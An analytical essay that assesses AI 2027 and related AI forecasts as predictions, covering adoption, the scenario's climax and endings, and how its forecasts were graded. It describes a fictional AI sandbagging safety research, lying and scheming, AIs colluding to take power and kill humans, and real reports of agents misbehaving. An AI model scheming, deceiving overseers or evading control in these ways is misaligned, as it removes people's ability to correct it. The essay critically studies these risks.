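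The speed-up also depends on things outside the laboratory. In the story's June 2027, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 10 times as fast, but overall progress only about 5 times as fast, because the supply of computing power grows at its normal rate. More than 80 per cent of American AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. By the story's own figures, a narrator in a Taiwanese factory would see part of what determines the speed of progress.

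In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan dispute the last part of the defence. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on changes in what the models can do. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be checked and its performance on open-ended ones. They urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's dangers.

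Suppose a new medical use of AI takes 36 months to reach patients, with 3 months spent on research and 33 on approval, purchasing and training. Making the research 10 times as fast would only shorten the total to 33.3 months. If research took 30 of the 36 months instead, the same speed-up would cut the total to 9. The laboratory is the right setting for a forecast in the second case, but a forecast of the first should be set in the hospital.

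Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is strongest for jobs, medicine and economic growth, which depend on decisions in many separate organisations. A hostile AI is a harder case, since it wouldn't wait for organisations to approve its use. Yet in *AI 2027*, Agent-5 takes power through adoption by organisations, not by breaking out of its data centre. It becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials, who use it for hours a day, and anyone who refuses loses out to rivals who don't. This takes a few months, although in late 2026 of the same story the Department of Defense was integrating OpenBrain's AI slowly because of bureaucracy and purchasing rules. *AI 2027* attributes the faster adoption to Agent-5 being extraordinarily useful and persuasive. That may be enough, but the explanation also depends on how officials would behave, which people who have tried to introduce new software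 in a ministry would be well placed to judge.

### July 2027, seen from a hospital

In July 2027 of the story, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini. The model is cheaper than Agent-3 and still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Start-ups promise to transform almost every white-collar profession, and the model is hugely useful for remote work. The same month might look like this from a medium-sized hospital in Ohio:

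The head of IT hears about the release on the radio. By Friday, four start-ups have offered to take over the hospital's billing, and one has offered to read its scans. The billing manager wants to start on Monday. The hospital's lawyer asks who will be liable for a wrong billing code, and the malpractice insurer says it will reply in September. The company that runs the patient records won't connect them to a new product it hasn't tested. A nurse reads that outside testers got the model to explain how to make a biological weapon, and asks the union whether the hospital should be using it. Half the junior doctors are already breaking the rules by using it on their phones to write discharge letters, and are going home an hour early. In August, the board approves a trial in billing. In October, the *New York Times* publishes the memo about Agent-4, and the board suspends the trial while it finds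 out whether Agent-3-mini has the same problem.

The hospital is invented, and its delays are no better supported by evidence than OpenBrain's speed. But several claims that seem safe in the laboratory now look uncertain:

- **How fast people adopt the model.** The insurer and the records company could hold it up for a year. The junior doctors could also make official figures far too low.
- **The effect on jobs.** AI could do a quarter of 2024's remote jobs by October only if many thousands of employers had moved faster than this one.
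- **Who can stop OpenBrain.** Insurers, courts and state regulators can't stop the company's research, but they can restrict the use of its products without waiting for Congress, and so reduce the income that helps pay for the research.
- **Whether the release goes smoothly.** OpenBrain gave outside testers the model only a week before launch. A hospital might want more than the company's word that nobody can get round the safeguards.
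- **What the public does.** In the story, people disapprove of OpenBrain and carry on using its products. Patients and staff could refuse to use them, as the nurse might.

Other claims don't change, because nothing that happens in Ohio affects how likely it is that China stole Agent-2 or that AI research is going 10 times as fast as it would without AI. The hospital's narrator also has a blind spot, which could be the more dangerous one. While the board waits for its insurer, OpenBrain is developing Agent-4, and nobody at the hospital will hear about it until October.

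## What do a climax and an ending make authors assert?

The climax of *AI 2027* is a committee meeting in October 2027. For the meeting to matter, China has to be close behind, someone has to have caught Agent-4 scheming, the public has to know about it, and ten people have to have the power to stop it. Anyone who writes the scene has to forecast all four. The endings add forecasts about who survives and when, which a forecaster who stopped in 2027 could have left open.

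### From the theft to the vote

The authors give the most technical support to the theft of Agent-2. They explain in a note how spies with an insider's credentials could copy the model from about 25 servers, taking roughly 4 per cent of it from each. If each server sent out just under a gigabyte per second, its piece of about 100 gigabytes could be copied in a couple of minutes without a big spike in traffic. The active part of the operation would take less than two hours.

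That is a good argument that China could steal a model, but it is little evidence of whether China would do so in February 2027. In his commentary for MIRI, Harms doubted it, because he thought China's leaders were fairly content to follow closely and would rather collect algorithmic secrets than use up agents on stealing weights. He also thought the theft might not matter much, since a Chinese push to nationalise AI laboratories would alarm Washington in a similar way.

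The theft does matter to the meeting, though. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, but only two months behind in August 2027, after the theft. With a six-month lead, the committee could stop for a few weeks at little risk.

The discovery that Agent-4 is scheming is much less certain. OpenBrain finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when noise is added to its workings, as if it had been deliberately doing the work badly. Probes also suggest that it thinks about deception more than its job requires. But *AI 2027* says in a note that it is "very plausible" that nobody would catch such scheming, because Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman and its authors don't know how hard a real company would look. If nobody caught it, there would be no memo, no leak and no vote on the memo's warnings. OpenBrain would keep using Agent-4, and something like the race ending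 would follow without a climax.

Because the story forks only after OpenBrain catches Agent-4, the slowdown ending can look more likely than it was earlier in the story. Suppose OpenBrain has a 50 per cent chance of catching Agent-4, and the committee then has a 50 per cent chance of voting to slow down. On the day of the meeting, the two endings are equally likely. A month or two earlier, the slowdown has only a 25 per cent chance, because the committee votes only if Agent-4 is caught.

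Everyone learns the same thing from the leak on the same morning, so Congress, foreign governments and the White House can all react within one chapter. Harms expected a weaker reaction, with many serious people deciding that the newspaper was exaggerating. After the leak, 20 per cent of Americans in the story name AI as the country's most important problem, which he took to mean that the vast majority still didn't take it seriously. He is wary of any account in which a country "wakes up", because he thinks most people change their minds gradually.

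The authors do have a reason for leaving the decision to a few people. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that if AI advances this fast, there won't be time for a grassroots campaign or even legislation, so safety will depend on a company's leaders, its alignment team, and how much the rest of the staff complain. That inference is reasonable if takeoff lasts months, but it doesn't hold if takeoff lasts ten years.

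Even if a few people decide the outcome, they may not decide it in one meeting, and the story itself contains several decisions. In the slowdown ending, the committee first cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory. It shuts Agent-4 down only after researchers question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies. In the race ending, the president rejects a Chinese offer of a pause in November, and the committee gives Agent-5 more freedom. People still have some chance of keeping control until the end of December.

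Alexander also suggests that the most important difference between the endings is whether the AIs think in English or in "neuralese", which people can't read. OpenBrain adopts neuralese in March 2027, without a vote, because it makes the model more capable. Alexander hopes that real researchers considering neuralese will remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in the story. If he is right about its importance, the worst mistake was an engineering choice made seven months before the climax, and a reader who had learned to watch for a dramatic vote would have missed it.

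### Warnings and decisions in 2026

In the real 2026, warnings came from many places over several months. In July Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had contained an intrusion and told the police days before OpenAI traced the activity to its own internal testing. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international system that could slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward no matter what "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue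 AI incidents...*, October 2026).

OpenAI also made a decision a little like the committee's that autumn, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. Holding the model back did not end the race, and in November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The decision was also narrower than the one in the story, because it concerned a public release, whereas the committee votes on whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 internally.

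These events make it less likely that the public will first hear of a misbehaving AI from a leaked memo. After a year of such reports, people might believe the memo more readily, or might see it as just another case. The events don't show that the story is wrong about 2027, since the models involved were much less capable than Agent-4 and a single momentous decision could still come.

They also suggest that a vote inside one company would decide less than it does in the story. Fortune cites experts who think no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it. The companies instead wanted rules that would bind all of them, with a way to check that everyone had slowed down.

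Someone writing a history of 2026 could make almost any of these events the turning point, because she will know what happened next. If a treaty follows, the petition will look like its beginning, and if there is a disaster, the 19 cases will look like warnings that people ignored.

### How an ending changes the events before it

In *The Value of Narrativity in the Representation of Reality* (1980), the historian Hayden White compared narrative history with two medieval ways of recording the past. The *Annals of Saint Gall* list the years with short entries, such as a hard winter or a flood, and leave many years blank. A chronicle tells more of a story but breaks off in the writer's own time. Only the narrative history has closure, meaning that its ending settles the questions raised at the start and shows what the earlier events were leading to. White argued that historians add this closure,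 which real events don't have, and usually add a moral judgement with it.

In *The Sense of an Ending* (1967), the critic Frank Kermode tried to explain why people want endings. He pointed out that a clock repeats much the same sound, but people hear "tick-tock", with the second sound finishing what the first began. He thought a plot organizes time in a similar way. Prophecies of the apocalypse do this to history, letting people who live in the middle of events feel that those events lead somewhere. When a predicted date passes without the world ending, believers often calculate a new one.

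The introduction to *AI 2027* mentions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked of a "glorious future". The race ending, in which almost everyone dies, closes with the sentence "Earth-born civilization has a glorious future ahead of it—but not with us." The echo makes the whole story read like a reply to Altman, which gives it closure. This is good writing, but it has no bearing on how likely the ending is.

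The story also contains the kind of moral judgement that White described. The committee loses everything if it carries on, and is rewarded with prosperity and space travel if it slows down. It could also slow down and still fail, because a few months weren't enough to make the AI safe. From what Lifland told AXRP, the authors took this possibility seriously, but neither ending shows it.

None of this makes *AI 2027* a prophecy in Kermode's sense. A forecast of disaster can have the shape of an apocalypse and still be right, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors publish probabilities that later events can count against. The comparison is useful for identifying claims the authors might not have made if they hadn't needed an ending.

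### Why almost everyone dies in 2030

The deaths in the race ending are one such claim. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50 per cent. He recalled that many of his co-authors were close to 50 per cent when they wrote the story. He was much more confident that misaligned AIs could kill all humans once they ran everything and everyone deferred to them.

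He is unsure whether they would bother. Keeping people alive would take very little effort, he said. The AI might have to build its factories a bit more slowly, or move everyone to Antarctica, and an AI that cared about humans even slightly might accept that. He also mentioned acausal trade, in which an AI does a favour for beings it can never contact, such as aliens who care about humans, because it expects them to do the same for it. But killing everyone would also take little effort, and the AI might see living people as an annoyance or a small risk.

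Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI has a 60 per cent chance of taking over, and a 45 per cent chance of killing everyone if it does. There are then three possible outcomes:

- AI takes over and everyone dies (27 per cent).
- AI takes over and people survive without power (33 per cent).
- People stay in control (40 per cent).

*AI 2027* has one ending in which humans keep control of AI and one in which AI kills them. It leaves out survival under AI rule, which in this example is more likely than extinction.

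The authors could reply that survival under AI rule might take several forms. People might live in luxury, on a reservation or as something like pets, and each of these could be less likely than extinction even if together they are more likely. A team whose members put the chance of extinction near 50 per cent could reasonably choose it if they had to pick one outcome, much as the team chose 2027 as the most likely year. But that choice makes it easy for readers to treat "AI takes over" and "everyone dies" as the same prediction, when the authors were far less sure of the second.

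The 2030 date has even less support. Filan, the interviewer, asked why an AI that became superintelligent in December 2027 would wait until 2030 to kill anyone. Lifland replied that it would lose almost nothing by waiting until it had enough robots and factories to survive without human help. He then said, "I don't think we thought that much about the exact timing." But even Harms, a sympathetic expert, took the timing as part of the forecast. He opened his commentary by writing that the authors predict a strong chance of all humans being "(effectively) dead in 6 years".

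The word "effectively" may matter there, because the authors think humans lose control long before they die. In the story this happens around December 2027, when the economy is booming, politics has become friendlier and almost nobody is worried, so *AI 2027* has to tell readers that "in retrospect" this was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. The biological weapons of 2030 give the story an unmistakable ending but don't change who is in charge.

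### Why there is a second ending

The authors' statement that they weren't trying to reach any particular ending can apply only to the race ending. They wrote the slowdown ending to reach a chosen result, starting from the same branch point and asking what would be most likely to leave humans in control. It is a conditional forecast of what success would look like if it happened, not an estimate of how likely success is.

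Even the race ending had to work as an ending, since its authors kept writing until they reached one. Forecasters who work forwards without a planned ending still have to decide when the story is finished. In a story about AI taking control, they tend to stop at an outcome nobody can reverse.

Filan asked why a forecast should have two endings. Lifland said the team wanted to show what success might look like and which decisions would matter, and found the exercise useful for their own thinking. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were, and thought two would appeal to more kinds of readers. But readers may assume that two endings presented side by side are equally likely, although Filan understood the authors to think the race ending more likely, and Lifland didn't disagree.

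The slowdown ending also depends on a lot of luck. OpenBrain has only a few months to make its AI safe, and its new training method happens to work. By April 2028, some safety researchers are begging for more time and don't get it. They can't be sure the AI is aligned, partly because AIs wrote most of the tests. Several powerful people also consider using the AI to seize power, but none does so before the election. Lifland agreed with Filan that humanity gets luckier than it should. Harms described the ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles" and thought it even less realistic than its authors did.

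Lifland said the team spent a while trying to write a slowdown that would still end well if alignment took much longer than two or three months. They couldn't make it realistic because they couldn't find believable reasons for the United States and China to wait that long.

This failure is mostly evidence about the team's starting point. By October 2027, the AIs are improving very quickly, China has stolen a model, and the United States and China are close to open conflict. An ending that needs several calm years can hardly start there. The group's later scenario, *AI 2040*, gets those years by having governments agree to slow down before such a crisis. The failed attempts are therefore a reason to act before a crisis, but much weaker evidence that no safe path exists.

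### Do the defenders stand still?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a different objection to the race ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it was. Yet the story's own charts show that medicine could cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, and a world with such medicine would probably be harder to infect than today's.

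For a biological attack, he estimates that better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. Tests that tell people at once when they are infected might cut it by another factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by another 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission by a factor of 18. He gives a range of about 10 to 20 and says this would stop even measles from spreading.

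That last claim holds only in the upper part of his range. Without any immunity or precautions, a person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others. Dividing by 18 gives between 0.7 and 1, so an outbreak would shrink or hold steady, but dividing by 10 gives between 1.2 and 1.8, so the disease would keep spreading. An AI could also design something worse than measles. But Buterin's argument doesn't require a perfect defence, because he thinks a good chance that the attack would partly fail might deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose.

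He also says his argument holds only if the AI doesn't control every local security force, can't hack all the defences at once, and hasn't persuaded people that they don't need defences.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that these conditions fail in the story. By 2030 all the superintelligences are misaligned and have agreed to cooperate, so nobody else can build the defences. The AIs could make a show of funding many protective projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined the discussion, thought this might expose the AIs, because people could ask outside experts to list the 50 most promising defences and compare that list with the AIs' own. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what a missing item meant. He pointed out that outsiders can already list reforms OpenAI hasn't made without agreeing that the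 company is acting in bad faith.

He conceded the point about the attack's neatness. He felt that whatever really happened would be much less "clean", because history is usually messy. He added that "we were under pressure to keep things simple and wordcount low." A messy war between people and AIs might have been a better forecast, but it would have needed many more pages.

Buterin's objection is strong against the scene in which almost everyone dies within hours, but weaker against the loss of control that precedes it. Kokotajlo's reply works only if no independent, trustworthy AI is left to help the defenders. The absence of such an AI follows from earlier choices in the story, including a single American leader and an AI that turns out hostile, so anyone who doubts those choices also has reason to doubt the ending.

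### Stopping early, or having no climax

Kokotajlo avoided the problem in 2021 by cutting the last chapter of *What 2026 Looks Like*. He had meant the forecast to continue through AGI and superintelligence, but he told Patel that he "basically chickened out" at 2027. The part he published held up fairly well.

The result is like one of White's chronicles. It stops because the writer can't see any further, and the writer doesn't have to make the earlier years lead up to a catastrophe or a rescue. But it leaves out the part that Kokotajlo most wanted to understand. *AI 2027* could have stopped at a similar point, after its better-grounded chapters on 2025 and 2026. Readers would then have had no theft, vote or deaths to dispute, but they would also have learned very little about why the authors were worried.

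In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how things might end, but without a climax. They argue that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they can't function without people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI can do the work and fight the wars, and most tax comes from AI businesses, these institutions can neglect people and still function.

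Each change makes the next one easier. A company that earns a fortune with hardly any employees can spend some of it lobbying for laws that suit it. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes has less reason to refuse those laws. Any company or country that keeps slower humans in charge risks losing to one that doesn't. People could eventually lose their influence for good. Kulveit and colleagues count that as an existential catastrophe, even though no AI has plotted against anyone and nobody has made a decision that looked disastrous at the time.

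If Kahneman and Tversky were right that people underestimate slow change, readers will probably find this future less believable than they should. That is a reason to take it more seriously, but not evidence that it will happen. Voters might object long before the process is complete, or a fast takeoff might happen first.

The argument is also hard to test because it has no dated events. Suppose that in 2040 AI does most of the paid work, elections still take place and most people are comfortable. People could disagree about whether this is a late stage of disempowerment or a rich and contented country, depending on whether they accept the argument. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and government. To use those measurements as a test, forecasters would have to agree in advance on how little influence is too little.

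## Does writing a story ever improve a forecast?

Writing a story can improve a forecast by making the author notice something missing, such as a technology that a treaty would require but nobody has built. There is much less evidence that it improves the author's probabilities. Kokotajlo's stories from 2021 and 2025 have both been fairly accurate so far, though more so about AI's capabilities than about how companies and the public would respond.

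### Scenario scrutiny

Someone who proposes a pause in AI development can do it in one sentence, without explaining who would check that everyone had paused. Someone who writes a story about the pause has to put inspectors in it and give them something to inspect with. Scenario scrutiny makes use of this difference. It tests a policy by trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which the policy succeeds. As AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes it, the method comes down to roughly four steps:

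1. Start from the present and write down how a government comes to adopt the policy.
2. After each event, ask what happens next, and whether everyone is doing what best serves their own interests.
3. If the story needs somebody to act against their interests, or needs something that doesn't exist, change the policy or add an earlier event that solves the problem.
4. Change the assumptions and see whether the policy still works. AI might be harder to align than expected, for example, or the head of the leading company might secretly want to be a dictator.

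The group's best example comes from its work on *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause in the story before either had an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. When they wrote this out, they realised that each country would need a way to check on the other, and that much of the technology needed did not exist. They added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story. They say this also changed their current policy priorities, since the research has to come before the agreement.

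Estimating a probability would not have exposed the problem, because a forecaster can give a 20 per cent chance of an American-Chinese pause by 2029 without asking what the inspectors would use. The discovery came from putting events in order and asking what each one required, which doesn't take characters, a climax or an ending. A plain list of prerequisites might have revealed the same gap, but the authors didn't try both methods.

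Some policies fail the test because they turn out to have no specific content. A person who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may find, when they try to describe it, that they don't know what it would involve. In a story where AI does all the office work and then learns to run robots, an author who thinks retraining displaced workers sounds sensible, by analogy with earlier machines, has to name the jobs those workers would retrain for. The group also quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks those who want America to beat China to AGI, "Then what?" America would still have to decide how to use a lead of, say, a year.

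Another of the group's examples shows how the method can mislead. The group considers how a law making AI companies liable for harm would help in *AI 2027* when OpenBrain doesn't know whether Agent-4 is aligned and DeepCent is two months behind. The law wouldn't help much, partly because OpenBrain is far ahead of its American rivals and works in secret. It could help a good deal in Veld's variant, where rival companies sell powerful models early and four hospital patients die. Because the result of testing a policy against one story depends partly on the actors in it, AI Futures Project recommends policies that would work in many different futures.

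Failing to write a plausible story in which a policy works should count for more than succeeding. Suppose that half of all proposed policies would work, and that a good writer can produce a plausible success story for 95 per cent of those that would and 60 per cent of those that wouldn't. Success then raises the chance that the policy works from 50 to 61 per cent, while failure lowers it to 11 per cent. AI Futures Project similarly calls failure "a big red flag" and treats success as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid.

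Kokotajlo thinks stories should complement ordinary forecasting, not replace it. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that writing out a possibility sometimes makes it seem less plausible, because the author can't fix the plot holes, and sometimes more plausible, because each step turns out to make perfect sense. Lowering a forecast because of plot holes is fairly safe, but raising one because each step makes sense is risky, since the whole sequence can still be unlikely. Tetlock's experts became less accurate after working through scenarios. AI Futures Project admits the danger and cites Kahneman and Tversky's simulation heuristic as a reason authors may overrate a scenario they have written.

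He also gave Collier a reason for writing stories that doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities. People who argue about "fast" and "slow" takeoff often talk past each other. If each of them writes a story, they can find out whether they disagree about anything.

### Recommendation and prediction in *AI 2040*

The introduction to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* presents the adoption of Plan A as a recommendation and the effects that follow as predictions. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. All AI research then becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040.

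The predictions are therefore conditional on a government adopting the plan, and they can't be tested if none does. For example, according to a footnote that one reader quoted, the average person's real wealth would grow about 200-fold during the 2030s.

The rule is clear, but it doesn't cover events in the story that are neither advice nor consequences of following it. For example, governments carry out the plan imperfectly and "only in the nick of time", and before the deal, both presidential candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI. The story needs such events because something has to persuade the governments, and readers have to decide for themselves how likely these events are.

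In *AI 2040*, the post announcing the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called the plan "plausible enough to aim for". A reader replied that its political assumptions needed spelling out. The reader argued that politicians would first have to accept that there is a race to superintelligence, which most would find absurd. A government that did accept it might take over the AI companies, a possibility the reader couldn't find in the scenario.

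In a comment on scenario scrutiny, another reader made the general point that every scenario rests on assumptions about who may decide, who can overrule them and who will comply without being forced. Asking whether everyone is following their interests reveals some of these assumptions, but not all. When someone else objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often ignore their country's interests, AI Futures Project called the question a sanity check. A plan can depend on a president behaving irrationally, but its author should give reasons to expect that.

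The introduction also shows how easily an illustration can turn into a prediction. It states that *AI 2027* "predicted" that the race would end in "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". Those were only the story's two endings, and they leave out a possibility Lifland takes seriously, that humans survive under AI rule.

### How *AI 2027* did in its first year

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's predictions for 2025, using data up to the end of that year. For each of 15 numerical predictions, they estimated a multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the story. A multiplier of 1 means real progress is as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

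OpenAI, for example, was worth $300 billion when the story came out in April 2025 and $500 billion that October. In the story, the leading company reached $500 billion in June. The rise took about two months in the story and six for OpenAI, so the multiplier is roughly a third. The team's own figure for company valuations was 44 per cent, which suggests that such results are sensitive to the exact dates and values used.

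The authors averaged the multipliers within each category and then combined the categories. Different ways of averaging gave results between 58 and 66 per cent, and the authors reported about 65. Counting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. They rejected that method because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they think is a weaker indicator of the pace of AI than measures of what AI can do. In July Lifland and Kokotajlo added that newer data pointed to about 75 per cent.

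People who grade their own forecasts have a reason to grade generously, but these two forecasters chose the less flattering average and published a spreadsheet that others can check. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's assessment from the autumn of 2025, was more favorable, placing real events about one month behind the story.

The multiplier also gives a quick way to update the forecast. The story's takeoff fills 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would last from about December 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave nearly the same dates, then moved them to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. By November, new evidence had brought their forecasts back to 2027.

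This is an advantage over a vague forecast, but it comes from the numbers and dates rather than the plot. A table of the same 15 predictions would have had the same advantage.

The story *AI 2027* did not clearly do better or worse than forecasts made without a story. It predicted that AI would score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, when the best score was 74.5. People who answered a survey about 2025 also guessed too high, predicting 88 per cent by the end of the year, when the real score was 81. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, so optimism can raise a forecast even without a story. On revenue, *AI 2027* came close, predicting $18 billion for the leading company against about $20 billion for OpenAI. The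 survey's respondents underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

Most of the story's qualitative predictions for 2025 were also on pace. For instance, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, and the agents struggled to find users. Some of these predictions were easy. As the authors point out, the account of how OpenBrain trains its model to follow written rules was already true of real companies at publication. Others are hard to grade. A reader of the Lifland and Kokotajlo post observed that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

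### The record of *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo's earlier story has had longer to go wrong. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Jonny Spicer picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and graded them in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). (The post adds up two of its columns wrongly, and the totals here correct them.)

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
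|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Spicer spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition and changed several scores after talking to Lifland, so the figures are rough and not wholly independent. They are still impressive. Every prediction that Spicer marked wrong was at least speculative at the time, so Kokotajlo didn't miss anything that experts then agreed on. Spicer also had the impression that specific technical claims did better than claims about society.

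In the technical part of Kokotajlo's story, models that predict text would become chatbots, then learn to write notes to themselves before answering, and then work in teams he called bureaucracies. For 2025, he wrote that running models for longer would replace making them bigger as "what's cool". All of this was close to what happened. He told Collier that he had just asked what the obvious next step was each time, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

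Kokotajlo did worse on chip factories, which he expected to end the shortage by 2024. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet, so that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives would be using entirely separate technology. Neither the propaganda nor the split arrived as he described, though he thinks the propaganda may be harder to see than he assumed. In his launch post for *AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then took it back and listed some errors. For example, Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022.

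Sometimes Kokotajlo was right about an event and wrong about its cause. He correctly predicted useful AI agents for 2025, but he expected companies to produce them by training language models on games such as *Diplomacy*. The companies instead trained them on problems in maths, coding and web research. A grader who marks only events will give him full credit and miss his mistake about the cause, which is the part a story adds to a list of dates.

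The best evidence for his method may be a question it led him to ask. While writing about 2026, he began to wonder what chatbots would say about their own feelings, and what would happen as companies trained them to give approved replies. He guessed that companies would first have chatbots flatly deny having feelings and later allow more nuanced answers. He now considers that guess partly right. He told Collier that he only thought to ask because he had reached that point in the story.

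People still read the essay because so much of it came true. To judge how accurate such stories usually are, you would also need to find the forgotten ones from 2021.

### Did the claims that carry the plot do worse?

A plot-bearing claim is one that later events in a story depend on, so changing it means rewriting them. If fitting forecasts to a plot distorts them, plot-bearing claims should be less accurate than incidental ones. The next table sorts 12 of the claims about 2025 in *AI 2027* into these two groups. Claims about computing power count as incidental because Lifland said the team could adjust those figures late without changing much else.

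| Claim | What happened | Held up? |
|---|---|---|
| **Plot-bearing** | | |
| AI speeds up AI research | 17% of the predicted pace | No |
| One company leads by 3–9 months | A lead of 0–2 months | No |
| The leader's internal models are far ahead of public ones | A smaller gap than in the story | No |
| AI completes longer and longer coding tasks | 104% of the predicted pace | Yes |
| **Incidental** | | |
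| The leading company's revenue | Slightly ahead | Yes |
| Growth in computing power | Mostly on pace | Yes |
| AI assistants struggle to find users | Correct | Yes |
| Agents are impressive but unreliable | Broadly correct | Yes |
| Coding agents work more like employees | Mostly correct | Yes |
| The leading company's valuation | 44% of the predicted pace | No |
| The score on SWE-bench Verified | Well behind | No |
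| No more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24 | One possible exception | Unclear |

One of the four plot-bearing claims held up, compared with five of the eight incidental ones. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but it could easily be chance. Even if the plot had no effect on which six of the 12 claims held up, four claims picked at random would include at most one of those six 27 per cent of the time.

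The result also changes with small decisions. The team's original graph of coding tasks contained an error, and measured against that graph's curve, progress was at 66 per cent of the predicted pace, not 104. If that counted as a failure, all four plot-bearing claims would have failed, and the chance of a result this lopsided would fall to 7 per cent. Anyone sorting the claims today also knows how they turned out, and could easily favour a theory without meaning to.

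The first row matters most. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, argued that the speed-up in AI research was the most important part of the forecast and that the overall figure of 65 per cent hid how badly it had done. Kokotajlo replied that the low score came mainly from a wrong starting point. When the team published the story, METR had not yet released a trial in which software developers took longer with AI tools than without them. The team later lowered its estimate for early 2025, but graded itself against the old one. He thought the speed-up had grown about as quickly as expected from a lower base. (Lifland's reply describes the pace as 17 per cent slower than predicted, which would make it 83 per cent, but he also calls the number "so low", so this looks like a slip.)

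The data were poor, as the graders acknowledged in the comments on their grading at AI Futures Project. The claim that scored worst in February was ahead of the story by November, according to METR's estimate for Anthropic. Valuations also recovered, and Lifland considered them about on trend within a few months of the grading.

*What 2026 Looks Like* gives the theory little support. Much of its plot depends on the sequence from chatbots to agents, which held up well, and the rest depends on the chain from propaganda to a divided internet, which failed. Perhaps the subject of a claim matters more than its place in the plot. Of the three failed predictions that the plot of *AI 2027* depends on, two were about how companies would compete and what they would keep secret. Spicer also found that Kokotajlo's predictions were less accurate about society than about technology.

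The plot of AI 2027 did preserve one error. The team kept a single leading AI company because changing that would have meant rewriting so much of the story, and this reason is better evidence of the plot's influence than a count. The theft, the discovery of Agent-4's scheming, the leak and the vote are all set in 2027, so the claims most shaped by the plot are still untested.

### Experiments with people and language models

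Planners have used scenarios for decades with little evidence that they improve judgement. By 1981, 38 per cent of the thousand largest American companies reported using them. But Phadnis et al. (2017) reviewed the research and found only three experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement, all with students as subjects. Two of the three examined confidence, with opposite results.

*Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) tested how scenarios affect the ranges people give for uncertain quantities. When asked for a range that is 90 per cent likely to contain next year's oil price, most people give one that is too narrow. Someone who has read one story about a war in the Gulf and another about a glut of oil may widen the range, because both extremes now feel possible. That person is probably overestimating how likely each story is. Schoemaker suggested that scenarios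 help by using one bias, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, overconfidence.

If he is right, the benefit comes from reading stories that differ from one another. The two endings of *AI 2027* differ in who survives, but superintelligence arrives at about the same time in both. A reader might well end up considering a wider range of outcomes but a narrower range of arrival dates.

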